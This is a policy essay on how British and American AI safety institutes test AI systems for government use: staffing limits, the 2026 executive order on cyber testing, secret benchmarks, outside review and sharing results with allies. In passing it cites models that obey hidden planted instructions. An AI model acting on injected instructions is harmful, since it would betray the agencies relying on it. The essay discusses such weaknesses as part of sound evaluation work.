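AISI has some of the best testers in government and good connections with the security agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These connections should help AISI understand what the agencies need, but it is unclear whether its staff can test systems on the agencies' intelligence records.

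AISI could not test everything. Suppose the British state had 200 new uses of AI a year that needed a full evaluation, and each evaluation took two people six weeks. The work would occupy more than 50 people full-time, or around half the technical staff AISI reports having. Its research on misuse and loss of control would suffer.

Testing products for government purchase could also damage AISI's relations with developers. AISI has no power to demand access to a model, so it depends on companies to provide it before release. A company might cooperate less after AISI failed its product in a government competition. An agency buying a model has more leverage because it can make access a condition of the contract.

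A certificate from the AI Security Institute (AISI) would create further problems. AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It is also part of a government that wants to adopt AI quickly and support British suppliers. Ministers might press it to approve a system they had already announced, and outsiders could reasonably suspect such pressure even if there were none. Busy managers might also treat the certificate as a reason to skip their own tests, although the next model update could make it out of date.

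AISI would probably do more good by setting methods and training testers. It already offers Inspect, a free program for writing and running evaluations, which an agency could use on a closed network without showing AISI any secrets. If each of the 17 defence organisations with a Responsible AI Senior Officer sent two people to work at AISI for a few months, defence would gain 34 trained testers who have the right clearances and know the work.

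AISI should join the agency's testers for a few systems, such as targeting tools and agents with wide permissions. Its findings should go to the official who accepts the risk, and stay on file if that official overrules them. That would give AISI influence without making it responsible for the purchase.

The United States has tried something similar for civilian buyers. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), published on 18 March, describes CAISI's agreement to support USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out generative AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, runs the platform. CAISI supplies tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and helps the GSA test models in real federal work. They also plan to develop guidelines and checklists for other agencies, and tools for measuring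 performance after deployment.

This is much closer to fitness testing than most of CAISI's work. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that the GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. It is unclear whether the guidelines have appeared. The GSA also wants agencies to adopt AI faster, so someone outside the GSA should check whether the checklists ever lead an agency to reject a product.

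CAISI could do the same for defence. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce told it to work with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and evaluations.

### How US testing changed in 2026

In the spring, CAISI's role seemed to be growing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that the government had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But CAISI had already lost a new director after a few days, and later in May the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

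The White House was also preparing an order that would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. President Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement, as CyberScoop reported. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, set a much shorter period. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the text, which has four main provisions on testing:

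- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.
- The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
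- Nothing in the testing section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Thirty days is a tight limit because AISI's first two tiers of testing can together take up to four weeks, before any full expert red teaming. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that hackers could target the model details that federal agencies collect.

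The order is about models' hacking ability, not their fitness for government use. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, is more relevant to fitness. It tells national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it is unclear how they should test for those qualities.

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish as much as possible. He noted that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

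In July, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, the platform that grades models on data it keeps private. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The platform measures how well models do useful work, so it resembles fitness testing more than the order does, but the first phase does not cover intelligence analysis.

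The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. The tests measure offensive cyber abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) confirms in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has not published it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

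By November, CAISI had become CAISSI and still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). Critics feared politicians would alter or suppress its findings, while others hoped the connection would bring it more influence and money. The Associated Press put CAISSI's annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer had also counted a loan, bringing the 2026 figure to about $15 million.

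CAISSI has continued to publish some research, although the same report said it had stopped. It published assessments of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 after the reported pause. On 24 November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). The pause therefore seems to have mostly affected reports on American models, which American and British agencies are most likely to buy.

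AISI could face similar pressure because it is also part of a government department. A law could require it to publish its methods and protect its right to report bad results. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI's role a legal basis, but officials could still ignore its findings. Transformer reported that CAISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them, but that its results seemed to have little influence on the decision.

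### The case for and against secrecy

Keeping a test secret keeps its questions out of models' training data. Classifying a benchmark also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can spot, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Results can be just as sensitive. If the coastline team published that its tool obeys 3% of hidden instructions, a hostile navy would know roughly how many documents to plant.

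But secret tests can contain mistakes that nobody corrects. Outside researchers could find the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench because the tasks were public. A classified benchmark with similar errors might stay in use for years, leading agencies to reject good products or approve bad ones.

Secrecy can also hide favouritism. Hickok points out that outsiders cannot know how officials set the threshold under the order, or whether they apply it consistently, although companies that take part will presumably learn their own scores. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Regulators of medicines and cars, by contrast, publish at least some of their criteria.

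Lawsuits have revealed little so far. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for documents about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government released 132 pages in September but blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

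Agencies have good reason to keep test questions and specific weaknesses secret, but little reason to hide their methods. An opponent gains very little from learning that an agency used 300 bundles, had two experts score each one and allowed three severe errors. A supplier has to know the required result anyway, because it will be in the contract.

### How outsiders can check secret results

An agency could decide separately who sees each kind of information:

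| Information | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Method, number of cases and scoring rules | Everyone | Outsiders can find faults in the design |
| Sample and retired test items | Everyone | Suppliers can prepare, and researchers can check the answer keys |
| Current test items | Testers and cleared reviewers | The items stay out of training data |
| Overall results | Other agencies and overseers, and the public if they would not help an opponent | Buyers avoid repeating work, and overseers can ask questions |
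| Specific weaknesses | Users, overseers and the supplier's cleared staff | Users know what to check, and the supplier can fix the fault |

CAISSI's draft guidance and NIST's platform already combine public methods with secret data. An agency could go further by replacing 50 of its 300 bundles each year and publishing the retired ones that contain no secrets. Researchers could then check the old answer keys for errors without spoiling the current test, though they would be doing so a few years late.

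Cleared reviewers can examine the current test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch the agency's errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

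These centres depend on government money, and many of their staff work closely with the agencies they would be assessing, so they are better able to resist pressure from a supplier than from a ministry. Britain could widen the choice of evaluators by giving security clearance to a small group of university statisticians and red-teamers, appointed for fixed terms. They would rescore a sample of results and record any disagreements, which the agency could answer but not delete.

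Overseers need less technical detail. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament can examine classified material about MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Judicial commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, review many of the agencies' warrants, so they would be a natural audience for the results of tests that check whether a system stays within a warrant. An annual report to the committee might state that an agency tested 40 systems, that 12 failed, and that officials still approved three of the 12 (these figures are invented). Committee members would not need to understand confidence intervals to ask why officials approved those three.

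### Sharing results with allies

AISI and CAISI have an agreement to share research and testing, and assessed Kimi K3 together in July. Allies can support stronger claims by pooling their results. If British testers find no severe errors in 300 bundles and American testers find none in another 300, each team can support a claim that the severe-error rate is below 1%, and together they can support a claim that it is below 0.5%. To pool results, both teams must have tested the same version on similar reports and used the same definition of a severe error. They should also write their answer keys separately, so that one team's mistakes don't affect both results.

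A second team may also notice what the first one missed. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered but none that CAISI had. This suggests that the United States benefits from British testing, although the companies chose what to list and CAISI may have found weaknesses they left out.

Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would accept the NSA's word that an AI system is suitable for them. The NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, so it might prefer not to disclose a weakness in a model that its targets use. GCHQ has a similar conflict of interest. An ally that learns only that a system passed cannot tell whether the testers left anything out, so partners should exchange methods, error counts and, where secrecy allows, examples of failures.

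They should also agree in advance on what each may do with a finding. Suppose AISI discovers that an American model follows instructions hidden in Russian text. British agencies would want the developer to fix it quickly, but telling the developer could reveal how AISI found the weakness, and telling the US government first could delay the fix. The agreement could let either country warn the developer after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the other gives a written reason to wait.
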